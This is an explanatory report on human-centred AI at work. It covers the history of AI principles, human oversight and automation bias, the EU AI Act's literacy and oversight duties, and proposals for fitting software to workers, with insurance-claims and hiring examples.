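# Human-centred AI at work: the principle that AI must serve people, and what it asks of training, collaboration and oversight

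## What human-centred AI means and where the principle came from

Human-centred AI is the principle that AI systems should serve human purposes and remain answerable to people. Governments, technology companies and religious leaders have endorsed versions of it since the late 2010s. At work, its supporters usually take it to mean that employees should learn to use AI systems, work alongside them, check their output and be able to overrule it. People disagree about how often that happens and how much good it does.

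An insurance company might use software to recommend payouts to its claims handlers. When a policyholder reports a burst pipe and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice, the software recommends £1,800, which the handler can approve or change. The software learned to value claims from a large stock of old ones, so nobody at the company wrote a rule that produces that figure. This makes it a self-learning system, meaning that it learns its behaviour from data and may keep changing in use, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote.

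EU law calls the firm that built the software its provider and the insurer that uses it the deployer. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, overrule or stop an AI system. Here, those are the handler's right to change the figure, a switch that halts payments, and a manager who backs her when she uses it. To oversee the system well, she needs AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use it with an understanding of its abilities, limits and risks. EU law also attaches extra duties to high-risk systems, which are those in a listed sensitive use or a regulated product. The list includes hiring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but probably not the valuation of burst-pipe claims.

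Suppose the software alone values 90 claims in 100 correctly, and the handler alone 85. If she approves everything, the pair scores 90 and her checking adds nothing. Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and it is tempting here because the software is right nine times in ten. Now suppose she corrects 6 of the software's 10 errors but spoils 2 of its 90 good valuations. The pair scores 94, which is better than either the person or the AI alone. This is called human-AI synergy. If she instead corrects 3 errors and spoils 8 good valuations, the pair scores 85, and the insurer would have done better to use the software alone.

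She overruled the software 11 times in the bad case and 8 times in the good one, so a count of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. The right measure is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is correct and overruling it when it is wrong.

To get better at this, she has to find out which valuations were wrong. But she rarely gets outcome feedback, which is news of the correct answer after each case, because customers who got too little may give up and those who got too much are unlikely to write in. After two years of approving figures, she may also find that she can no longer value a flooded kitchen unaided. This loss of ability through lack of practice is called deskilling. In Germany and some other countries, workers' representatives have a legal right, called co-determination, to share in certain decisions of the employer, which can include the introduction of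 software like hers. Her job would change again if the insurer bought an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The agent might write to the policyholder, query the invoice and pay, leaving her to look through a log of finished cases.

### Three claims under one name

People who call the use of AI at work human-centred may mean that AI should benefit people, that people should stay in control of it, or that it should support workers rather than replace them.

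Each can hold without the others. If an insurer dismissed all its claims handlers and used software to pay honest claims within an hour, customers would benefit, but nobody would control individual payouts and there would be no handlers left to support. A handler with full authority over 400 claims a day has formal control but a miserable job. If software settled every figure while she talked to distressed customers, she could have a pleasant, well-paid job but no control over payouts.

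The claims can also conflict. In the case where the pair scored 85 and the software alone 90, keeping the handler in charge meant more wrong payouts for the people the insurer was supposed to serve. Anyone who wants both benefit and control has to hope such cases are rare or argue that control is worth some errors.

Published lists of principles rarely discuss how the claim that AI should benefit people relates to the claim that people should control it. The international humanist movement's declaration, in Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025), presents the two as complementary. In consecutive items, it says that AI "must never displace human judgment" and that AI should be a tool that serves humanity "rather than enrich a privileged few". Official lists sometimes keep the claims further apart. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's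 *Appendix* of international examples, New Zealand's principles have one entry for human oversight and accountability and another for wellbeing, while support for workers is a separate heading under an American executive order.

### From Asilomar to Dumfries House

All three claims have early precedents. In 2017, researchers and executives meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI. The state's legislature later recited them in a resolution, available on LegiScan. The principles cover shared benefit and human values, and one describes a future in which automation leaves people their "resources and purpose".

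Support for workers was less consistent in Britain at first. In early 2018 the Bishop of Oxford, who sat on the House of Lords committee on AI, drew up ten commandments for the technology. One of them, reproduced in Tax Research UK's *The ten commandments of AI* (2018), was that AI's primary purpose should be "to enhance and augment, rather than replace, human labour and creativity". The committee's own code, in its report *AI in the UK*, has five principles, and none of them includes this requirement. The closest, as listed in MIT Technology Review's *UK lawmakers want to bring good old British decorum*, gives all citizens a right to an education that lets them flourish "mentally, emotionally, and economically" alongside AI. That right is worth having, but it is much weaker than a commitment to keep people in their jobs.

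The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Socitm's *Emerging principles*, a summary from a British association of public-sector technology managers, records that the UK and all the other G20 countries adopted them too. They consist of five values for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations to governments. The first value is benefit, worded as "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". The 2019 text included human control as an example of a safeguard, calling it "capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision changed this to "human agency and oversight", and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm. Workers appear mainly in the recommendations, where the member governments agreed to train people throughout their working lives and to help those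 displaced by AI, but did not promise to prevent displacement.

The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI came out a month before the OECD text. An expert group that the European Commission had appointed wrote them, and put "human agency and oversight" at the head of seven requirements. The group's most useful contribution was to separate three degrees of oversight:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, as when the claims handler approves each payout. The experts observed that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
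- With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while the system is under design and monitor it once it runs. Payouts would then go out automatically, and someone at the insurer would watch for trouble.
- With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it, including whether to use it for burst pipes at all.

The experts also wanted AI to support people in their work and help create meaningful work. Their checklist for companies included safeguards against over-reliance on AI. They could not compel anyone to follow their proposals, but the EU AI Act later made some of them binding.

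By then such texts were multiplying. The Australian consultant Roger Clarke kept a sourcebook of them, *Principles for AI* (2019), and a single revision in April 2019 added entries for a Japanese learned society, Sony, the Australian government and the European Commission. By the first AI Safety Summit four years later, the phrase had become standard diplomatic wording. The signatories of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible".

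The newest set of principles dates from 4 December 2026. That September, King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, and urged them to keep the technology under human control, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, then held confidential talks and published ten Dumfries House Principles. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy, according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026). The foundation calls the result a framework for "a human-centred approach"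 and says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The companies signed no formal document, according to *Machina Carta* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, and nobody is responsible for checking whether they comply.

The King's "Machina Carta" rules make all three claims, in softer forms than a reader might expect. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. The plainest, on benefit, is "AI must serve human beings and the environment." The heading on control is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports this as a statement that humans must always be in control, which is much stronger, since an insurer can be accountable for a payout that no person ever looked at. The word "ultimate" also leaves out most of working life. Thesis9,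 citing Politico, adds that the fuller text would let people appeal to a human being over the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security, so an insurance claim for a burst pipe would probably not qualify.

The heading on work is that AI "can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity". It has no equivalent of the bishop's "rather than replace". An insurer could halve its claims department, give the remaining staff the interesting cases, and plausibly argue that it had honoured the principle. The companies that such principles would restrain helped to draft them, which may partly explain the soft wording. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads an international association for safe AI, welcomed the text but, according to Thesis9, told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though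 they alone decide what happens.

### What changes when the software learns

People worried about machines at work long before any of these lists were written. Software that learns adds two difficulties, and both affect whether a claims handler can do what the principle requires of her.

Her system's errors are hard to foresee. When an older program misvalued a claim, a programmer could find the faulty rule and say which other claims it had affected. Instead of such rules, a self-learning system has a very large set of numbers, which training adjusted until the outputs matched past payouts. If short descriptions mostly went with small losses in the old claims, the system may undervalue a ruined kitchen because the owner, who writes poor English, described it in only three lines. No one chose that, and the handler has no particular reason to suspect it, since the same system may be excellent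 on hundreds of claims that look harder to her.

An AI system's behaviour can also change after training ends. Some systems keep learning from new cases. Many others change only when the provider issues a new version, which may be better on average but worse on the claims where the handler had learned to trust the system. Even a system that stays the same can become less accurate when conditions change, for instance when building costs jump and its estimates of normal repair bills go out of date. In its current definition of an AI system, the OECD notes that such systems differ in their "adaptiveness after deployment". Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in Ditchley's announcement that engineers have to test and monitor systems "as they evolve" and be ready to intervene.

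If the system learns from the handler's decisions, each wrong figure she approves becomes training data marked as correct. Automation bias then lets the error through and also trains the system to repeat it, and the record will show her and the system agreeing more and more.

### Where people disagree

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects the principle itself. The quarrel is over what it requires at work, and four views have taken shape.

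- Trained people must oversee AI at work, with the authority to overrule it, a position that the EU AI Act puts partly into law.
- Employers must fit machines and jobs to workers, who should share in the decisions. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* and a set of German design criteria both point this way.
- Workers gain most from wide access to AI tools and to the skills for using them.
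- Human oversight is often a false safeguard, because the person in the loop misses the errors and then takes the blame for them.

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can address. The first is whether people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. If they usually do worse, keeping the claims handler in the loop reduces accuracy and has to be justified on other grounds. The second is whether training makes people better at working with AI and at catching its errors, as supporters of oversight and supporters of wide access both assume. The third is whether relying on AI erodes the skills needed to check it. If it does, wide access could slowly weaken oversight. The fourth is whether workers have the time, authority and incentive to overrule AI. A handler who gets ninety seconds a claim, and has an awkward conversation with her manager whenever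 she changes a figure, will probably approve the AI's figure.

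## The view that trained people must oversee AI at work

People who hold this view accept software that ranks, scores and makes recommendations at work, as long as someone who understands it monitors it and has the power to overrule it. The case for this is clearest in hiring.

Suppose a supermarket chain advertises 40 trainee manager jobs and receives 2,000 applications. Software that learned from the chain's past hires scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a recruiter invites the top 200 to interview. One applicant, who spent four years nursing her father, scores 31 because the chain has rarely hired anyone with such a long gap in employment.

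If the chain was wrong to turn the applicant away, somebody should have to answer for it. A recruiter can explain the decision, reverse it, and be disciplined for making it carelessly. Software can explain and reverse a decision to some extent, but it can't be disciplined. The chain is legally responsible with or without a recruiter, but companies act through particular people. If nobody looked at the application, the chain can blame the software firm, and the software firm can blame the chain's old hiring records.

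A person can also hear an objection. The applicant may write in to explain the gap, and older scoring software could not process such a letter. Current language models can read it and revise the score, so this argument is weaker than it was a few years ago. The remaining argument is mostly about responsibility, because the applicant wants a hearing from somebody who can change the outcome and will have to defend it.

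Finally, a person may notice when a system is given a case or put to a use that it was not built for. One such case is an applicant who ran a large warehouse as an army quartermaster but whose record is unlike any in the old data. On unintended uses, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the OECD principles, which present oversight as a guard against problems from "uses outside of intended purpose" and from misuse. If managers began using the applicant scores to choose whom to make redundant, the software would go on producing scores, but a trained recruiter might object.

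Scale makes all this more pressing. Recruiters have prejudices too, but these differ, so an applicant one recruiter dislikes can try another employer. If fifty employers buy the same software, it may reject her fifty times. This is a reason for human checks even where the software's decisions are better on average.

These arguments place different requirements on the recruiter. To answer for a decision, she needs real control over the software, though she does not have to be more accurate than it. Without that control, she is only there to take the blame. To catch odd cases, she has to be good at spotting them, and critics such as the scholar Ben Green doubt that people in her position reliably are.

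### One hiring system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides the work of oversight between the software firm, as provider, and the supermarket chain, as deployer. The Act's high-risk list covers tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Having a recruiter make the final choice may not take the chain's software off that list. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a briefing for employers, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, the classification depends on how much the system actually influences the decision, and a formal human sign-off does not necessarily exempt it.

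Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build oversight into the software, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For the supermarket chain, the provider might build a screen that shows which parts of an application lowered its score, and instruct the chain to have a recruiter read fifty rejected applications a week. Before selling the system, the provider also has to show that it meets the Act's requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, and enter it in a public EU database.

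The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions. The recruiter should know, for example, that the software learned from past hires and may mark down career gaps.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives people information or recommendations for their own decisions. A ranked list of applicants does exactly that.
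- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 31 may mean "unlike the people we hired before", which is not the same as "unsuitable".
- Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If every graduate of one university scored zero after an update, the recruiter could stop the rankings and go back to reading applications.

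The article requires the provider to support a recruiter's awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on software, but it contains no test of whether she catches errors. She can know about the bias and still rely too heavily on the software. Every item on the list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Hiring has no such rule, so one recruiter may be enough for 2,000 applications.

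Article 26 requires the deployer, here the chain, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A recruiter who doesn't know how the scores are produced lacks competence and probably training. A recruiter who understands the scores but needs a regional director's permission to invite a low scorer lacks authority, and one who has permission but nobody to call when the rankings look wrong lacks support.

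According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the chain must also follow the provider's instructions, make sure any data it feeds in is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the chain has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use of the system.

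Before it starts using the system, the chain must also tell workers' representatives and the affected workers about it, including employees who apply for promotion through it. It must tell outside applicants too. These duties don't give staff a say in whether the chain buys the software, though national consultation rules may. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the decision and complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that enforce the Act. Fines for breaching most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Articles 14 and 26 put their duties on companies, so the Act secures personal responsibility only indirectly, by making each deployer choose someone to oversee the system.

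### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring and the other listed uses, but that July the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

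The official reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed the Commission's August 2025 deadline for detailed technical standards, and some governments were slow to set up their enforcement authorities. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on its own later finding that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas.

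The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date, that model is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Orrick, an American law firm, interprets the exemption the same way in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A supermarket chain that buys its hiring software in November 2027 may therefore never have a duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it.

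It is hard to say what counts as a significant change of design for a self-learning system, and the recital that explains the exemption gives no test. A version retrained on last year's hires could keep the same screens and purpose but rank people quite differently.

### The older rule on automated decisions

Applicants already have one protection against software that nobody supervises. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their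 side and contest the decision.

The GDPR rule depends on whether a person took part in the decision at all, whereas the AI Act's duties concern whether that person was equipped to take part. Article 22 would apply if the chain's software rejected the lowest 1,800 applicants on its own. If a recruiter confirmed all 1,800 rejections with one click, the chain would argue that a human had decided. Regulators and courts will have to settle how much she must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated.

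Under the AI Act, the recruiter's click would probably not take the software out of the high-risk category, and the recruiter would need competence, training, authority and support. But the GDPR gives the applicant a right she can use herself, already applies, and makes no exception for old software.

The Commission also wants to loosen Article 22, through a separate proposal on data law. AK Europa objects that this would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The change may not be adopted, since member governments' first compromise draft appears to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

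### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied to every provider and deployer since February 2025, whatever the level of risk, so it covers the supermarket chain that uses hiring software and also a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot.

The original wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. They must still consider these people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which the system will be used, and the people on whom it will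 be used.

Summaries often misstate the current rule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the employer's duty altogether and leave the Commission and governments to encourage literacy. Parliament rejected the idea in March 2026, and the adopted text follows Parliament's alternative almost word for word, according to Cuatrecasas. Some accounts still describe the Commission's proposal as the outcome. Others give the old rule, including Legal 500's briefing from November 2026, which says employers must ensure "adequate AI literacy".

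The change is also smaller than some descriptions suggest. The old text already included the words "to their best extent", so employers only ever owed an effort, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, calls the change a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The new text removes the target for that effort. An inspector could once have asked whether the chain had done its best to bring the recruiter up to a sufficient level, but would now ask whether it took suitable measures to help her learn.

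### What the law leaves to employers

Neither Article 4 nor Article 26 sets a number of hours for training or checking. If the chain gives its recruiter two working days of seven and a half hours for 2,000 applications, she has 27 seconds for each. She could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Article 26 does not mention time and preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources.

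The content of training is nearly as open. The main official guide, the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, is a set of questions and answers from May 2025. At a minimum, it expects an organisation to:

- give its people a general understanding of AI, including which systems the organisation uses and what their opportunities and dangers are;
- consider whether it is a provider or a deployer;
- consider the risks of its particular systems, and what staff need to know about them;
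- build its training on those answers, allowing for what people already know and for whom the systems affect.

The guide is more useful on particular cases. A company whose employees write adverts with ChatGPT must tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. Asking staff to read the instructions for use is insufficient for high-risk systems and may well be insufficient for others. People with a degree in AI normally need no further training, though that depends on the tool.

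Under the guide, organisations have no obligation to measure what employees know, and they need no certificate, AI officer or set course format. An internal record of training is acceptable evidence. The European Commission also keeps a collection of more than 40 literacy schemes from companies and public bodies, but copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

All this guidance predates the Omnibus, but its main points appear to stand. In October 2026, *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea sobre alfabetización*, in the Spanish outlet OKDiario, gave the same ChatGPT example and also reported that no course or certificate is compulsory.

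National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026, and penalties depend on national law. According to the Commission's guide, a penalty is more likely if there is proof that poor training led to an incident. The closest thing to a test of competence may therefore come after someone has been harmed.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance with Article 4, and requires a board of national representatives to recommend common objectives. It also adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The original list included Article 14 but not Article 26, so deployers had no promise of official guidance on what "competence" or "authority" means for them. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

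### Was it right to soften the literacy duty?

The lawmakers give their reasons in a recital to the Omnibus. They say that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms, and that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of regulations and sanctions. AI Campus (2026), a publicly funded German platform that offers free AI courses, welcomed the new text as pragmatic.

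This argument has some merit. The old article held the bakery and the supermarket chain to the same undefined "sufficient level". A vague requirement backed by penalties can also encourage paperwork, because an employer can easily show an inspector a standard online course and a list of attendees, even if nobody learned to question a score.

One argument against the change is that the recital refers to data on the compliance burden without giving figures, and does not discuss whether the stricter wording had made anyone better at using AI. Removing the target also weakens a defence workers had. A recruiter whose manager blames her for missing an error could once have replied that the chain had never tried to bring her up to a sufficient level. The chain can now more easily answer that it supported her.

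Governments may now take on some of the work that the old wording gave to employers, but they have promised little. In November 2026, EU education ministers agreed non-binding conclusions urging member states to teach people of all ages to use AI critically and responsibly (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work*, 2026).

Defenders of the change can point out that Article 26 is as strict as before. Once it applies, the chain will need an overseer with the necessary competence and training, even though Article 4 now requires less of the bakery. This is the best argument for the softer wording, but the EU weakened it by postponing Article 26 at the same time. Until December 2027, the weaker Article 4 is the only training duty that the AI Act places on an employer with a hiring system, and it may remain the only one for a system that qualifies for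 the older-systems exemption.

The EU could have kept the "sufficient level" requirement for the listed high-risk uses and relaxed it for other uses, which would have answered most of the complaints about small firms. How much was lost depends on whether AI literacy training helps people catch errors. Researchers have started to test this in trials.

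## The view that machines and jobs must be fitted to workers, who share in the decisions

AI literacy duties, whether strictly or softly worded, change the worker but not the software. Many specialists in work design, along with trade unionists and the Pope, think employers should start by fitting the software to the worker.

The claims handler's screen shows the software's figure in large type, with the payment box already filled in and a green button underneath. The photographs are two clicks away. To change the figure, she has to complete a form with five compulsory fields, and she has ninety seconds per claim. Her employer notices that she approves nearly everything and sends her on a half-day course about automation bias. She comes back able to explain why she relies too much on the software, but the screen, the form and the time limit haven't changed. The insurer has adjusted a worker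 to make up for a machine's faults, which goes against the principle that machines should serve people.

Supporters of this view accept the need for training, but they would first fix the screen, the workload and the split of tasks, with advice from the workers affected. They would then train workers for whatever those changes don't solve. Plenty of training would still be needed, since a worker can't learn from a screen, for example, what a slow leak does to the back of a kitchen unit.

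The AI Act partly reflects this view, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. But it treats the overseer mainly as a safeguard for other people. A recruiter could have all the competence and authority that Article 26 requires and still spend a miserable day confirming an AI system's rankings of candidates. People who want machines to fit workers also care about the quality of her working day and whether she had any say in it.

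### Twelve criteria, tried on a claims desk

A German white paper from 2020 gives a usable list of what "fitting" means. Norbert Huchler, of the Institute for Social Science Research in Munich, wrote it with colleagues for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-backed network of specialists in self-learning systems. In acatech's *Criteria for AI in the company*, a summary from Germany's academy of engineering, Huchler gives the aim as AI that complements what workers can do, without having to replace them or compete with them. The paper has four groups of three criteria:

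- Protection of the individual covers health and safety, data protection and responsible recording of performance, and freedom from discrimination.
- Trustworthiness covers the quality of the data, explanations that people can follow, and clear responsibility and liability.
- A reasonable division of work means that the system suits the task and relieves the worker, that the worker keeps control of the situation, and that the system adapts to individuals and tolerates mistakes.
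- Supportive working conditions means room to decide and varied work, chances to learn and gain experience, and contact and cooperation with other people.

To meet the demand for explanations, the handler's screen would show the photographs and invoice next to the figure, along with the details that pushed it up or down. She could then see that a three-line description had cost the policyholder £600. To tolerate mistakes, the software would give her an hour to take back a payment. To adapt to individuals, it would show a new handler its figure at once, but let a colleague with twenty years' experience choose to write down her own first.

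The division of tasks is harder to get right. The obvious split, in which the software takes every easy claim, may leave the handler with nothing but house fires, suspected fraud and people in tears, which is a problem under the health criterion. The insurer could instead let the software read invoices and look for duplicate claims, and leave her a mixture of valuations. To keep control of the situation, she must also be able to take over a case as well as stop the software. If an AI agent has already written twice to the policyholder and queried the plumber's bill, she can take over only if the system presents the case so that she can understand it in a minute or two.

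Her job as a whole would change as well. The software can log how long she spends on each claim and how often she departs from its figure. The insurer could use that log to find where the software goes wrong or to rank handlers by speed, but the criterion on performance recording weighs heavily against ranking. To meet the learning criterion, she would value some claims without the software and later see what a surveyor found, which also guards against deskilling. Cooperation would mean keeping the ten minutes in which handlers ask each other about odd cases, because these conversations tend to disappear once software sends each claim to one handler's screen.

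These aims conflict. To tell her which of her changes were right, the insurer must keep a record of them under her name, and a manager who wanted to rank handlers would need the same record. Time spent learning also reduces the relief from work. A list of criteria can't settle such conflicts, so people have to choose, and the German network Plattform Lernende Systeme wants workers to be among them. In a paper on managing change, it recommends working with employees and their representatives from the outset and telling them how the system works, and calls their involvement a decisive factor in whether the change succeeds. The reasoning in its *Work, Training and Human-Machine Interaction* is partly practical, since workers have experience and knowledge that the designers lack.

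### More automation need not mean less control

The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that an insurer does not have to choose between software that settles claims quickly and a handler who stays in charge. The belief that giving her more say reduces efficiency is, he argued, an old mistake. In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-step ladder of automation. At step 1 the computer offers no help, at step 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at step 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The handler with the green button is on step 5. On a ladder like this, automation can increase only if her say decreases.

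Shneiderman replaced the ladder with a grid, with human control on one axis and computer automation on the other. In his best illustration, he designs a device for each corner of the grid, all for pain relief in hospital patients. The table pairs each design with one of his everyday examples.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano. For pain, the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose, and a simple lock limits how often. | A phone camera. For pain, the patient squeezes a trigger, and software with sensors works out a safe dose. |
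| Low human control | A mousetrap. For pain, a drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. | An airbag. For pain, a machine sets the dose from the time of day, activity and body sensors. |

The fully automatic machine's sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels. The patient knows that, but doesn't know what dose is dangerous for their age and disease. The top-right design uses both kinds of knowledge. It also explains the limits to the patient, and a control centre in the hospital monitors hundreds of the devices, deals with failures and collects data for the next version.

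The same idea works for insurance. The software has data on what thousands of kitchen floors cost to replace. The handler knows from a phone call that the policyholder had ripped out half the floor a week before the leak. A top-right screen, high in both automation and human control, would let her enter that fact, recalculate the figure, and warn her if the result broke the terms of the policy. She could then adjust the valuation, whereas the green button only lets her accept or reject it, and the insurer would lose no automation. For a related reason, Shneiderman dislikes the popular description of computers as teammates or collaborators. He thinks of them as things that people operate, and expects designers to build better tools once they stop imagining partners.

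He doesn't think everything belongs in the top-right corner. An airbag must act before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano for the sake of playing it. He also warns about both edges of the grid. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic control system that they left it out of the manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why jet engines can't go into reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, still presents the grid and both dangers. It adds that the right position on the grid depends on context, such as how fast the action must be and how much the person needs to learn.

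The grid has a weakness as a guide to office work, because many of Shneiderman's successful examples, such as cameras, thermostats and lifts, let users see almost at once whether they got what they wanted. If the camera focuses on a bush, the photographer taps the face behind it. The claims handler rarely finds out whether her decision was right, so finer controls may not help her make better ones. Shneiderman admits he has no answer yet to deskilling, or to the difficulty of staying alert when people seldom have to act. He also says the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy. Until it has them, any insurer can claim the top-right corner because its software has an edit box. The grid does refute the claim that more automation must always reduce human control, which is the excuse employers are most likely to use.

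### What Leo XIV wants from employers

Huchler and Shneiderman have little to say to a handler whose job disappears, but Pope Leo XIV has more to say in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) on AI. Paragraphs 150 to 156 concern work.

Quoting an earlier Church text, he writes that AI "frequently forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines", when designers should have built the machines to support the workers. He says this leads to deskilling, automated surveillance and rigid, repetitive tasks. He welcomes machines that take over arduous or dangerous work, but he holds that protecting employment must remain the general rule and that higher profits can't justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs".

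His reason is that work does more than bring in money. It helps people develop, lets them contribute to something and gives their day structure, so a rich society that employed only a small fraction of its members would harm the rest even if it paid them. Readers who think a good income and free time would be a fine substitute will disagree, and the paragraphs on jobs are much less convincing without this premise.

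According to paragraph 156, every introduction of automation or AI should come with verifiable measures to protect workers' employment, retraining and participation. Public policy should make continuous training and job changes available to everyone, so that individuals don't bear the burden of adapting alone. Companies should count the quality and dignity of work among their measures of success.

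An insurer that promised to "support our people through the transition" would not meet Leo's demand, because the promise is not "verifiable". It could meet the demand by publishing, before the claims software went live, how many handlers it would still employ in two years, how many paid hours of retraining each would get, when staff representatives saw the plan, and what they changed in it. An outsider could check all of this. The word "every" also means that Leo's demand, unlike the AI Act's strictest duties, has no list of sensitive uses and no exemption for older systems.

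The pope names no one to check compliance and no penalty for failing, and an encyclical has no legal force. He leaves open how far to protect jobs when doing so makes a service worse for customers, who have human dignity too. The word "systematically" may exempt a single round of redundancies. He accepts that no one model suits every country, and calls on unions to be open to new kinds of employment and not merely defend the old ones.

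### Europe's agreement on deciding together

Europe's employers and unions had accepted much of this on paper six years earlier. On 22 June 2020 the European Social Partners (2020), meaning the main employers' associations and the European Trade Union Confederation, signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. It covers the whole EU economy, public and private. The signatories agreed that human control over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace", and they set out a five-stage process for managers and workers' representatives to go through together:

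1. They explore the technology and build enough trust to talk openly about it.
2. They map the benefits and risks, for skills, workload, health, working relations and the organisation of work.
3. They agree on an overview and set goals for the enterprise.
4. They adopt measures, with a timetable, resources and clear roles, and possibly a pilot first.
5. They monitor the results together, and go round again if necessary.

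The fourth stage is the most valuable for the claims desk because handlers could try the software on real claims for two months, and their representatives could ask for the photographs to be moved before anyone signed a final contract.

The agreement is more specific about training than the AI Act. If an employer asks a worker to take training directly linked to the firm's digital changes, the employer pays, unless a collective agreement or national practice provides otherwise. The training should take place during working hours where possible, and the worker should be compensated when it doesn't. The signatories also wanted employers to redesign jobs so that people whose tasks disappear can stay on in a new role. When AI affects a worker's recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, the worker should be able to request human intervention and contest the decision.

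Almost all of this appears under the heading "measures to be considered". The signatories' member organisations had three years to put the agreement into practice in their own countries. If one of them had done and reported nothing after four years, the only sanction was that the European bodies could take "joint actions" with the national ones to find a way forward. Senatori (2020), a labour lawyer, saw the procedure as the most promising innovation, because it brings employers and workers together at every stage of introducing a technology. *European Social Partner Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, from the service union federation UNI Europa, stresses the commitments on skills and on keeping people in work when their jobs change.

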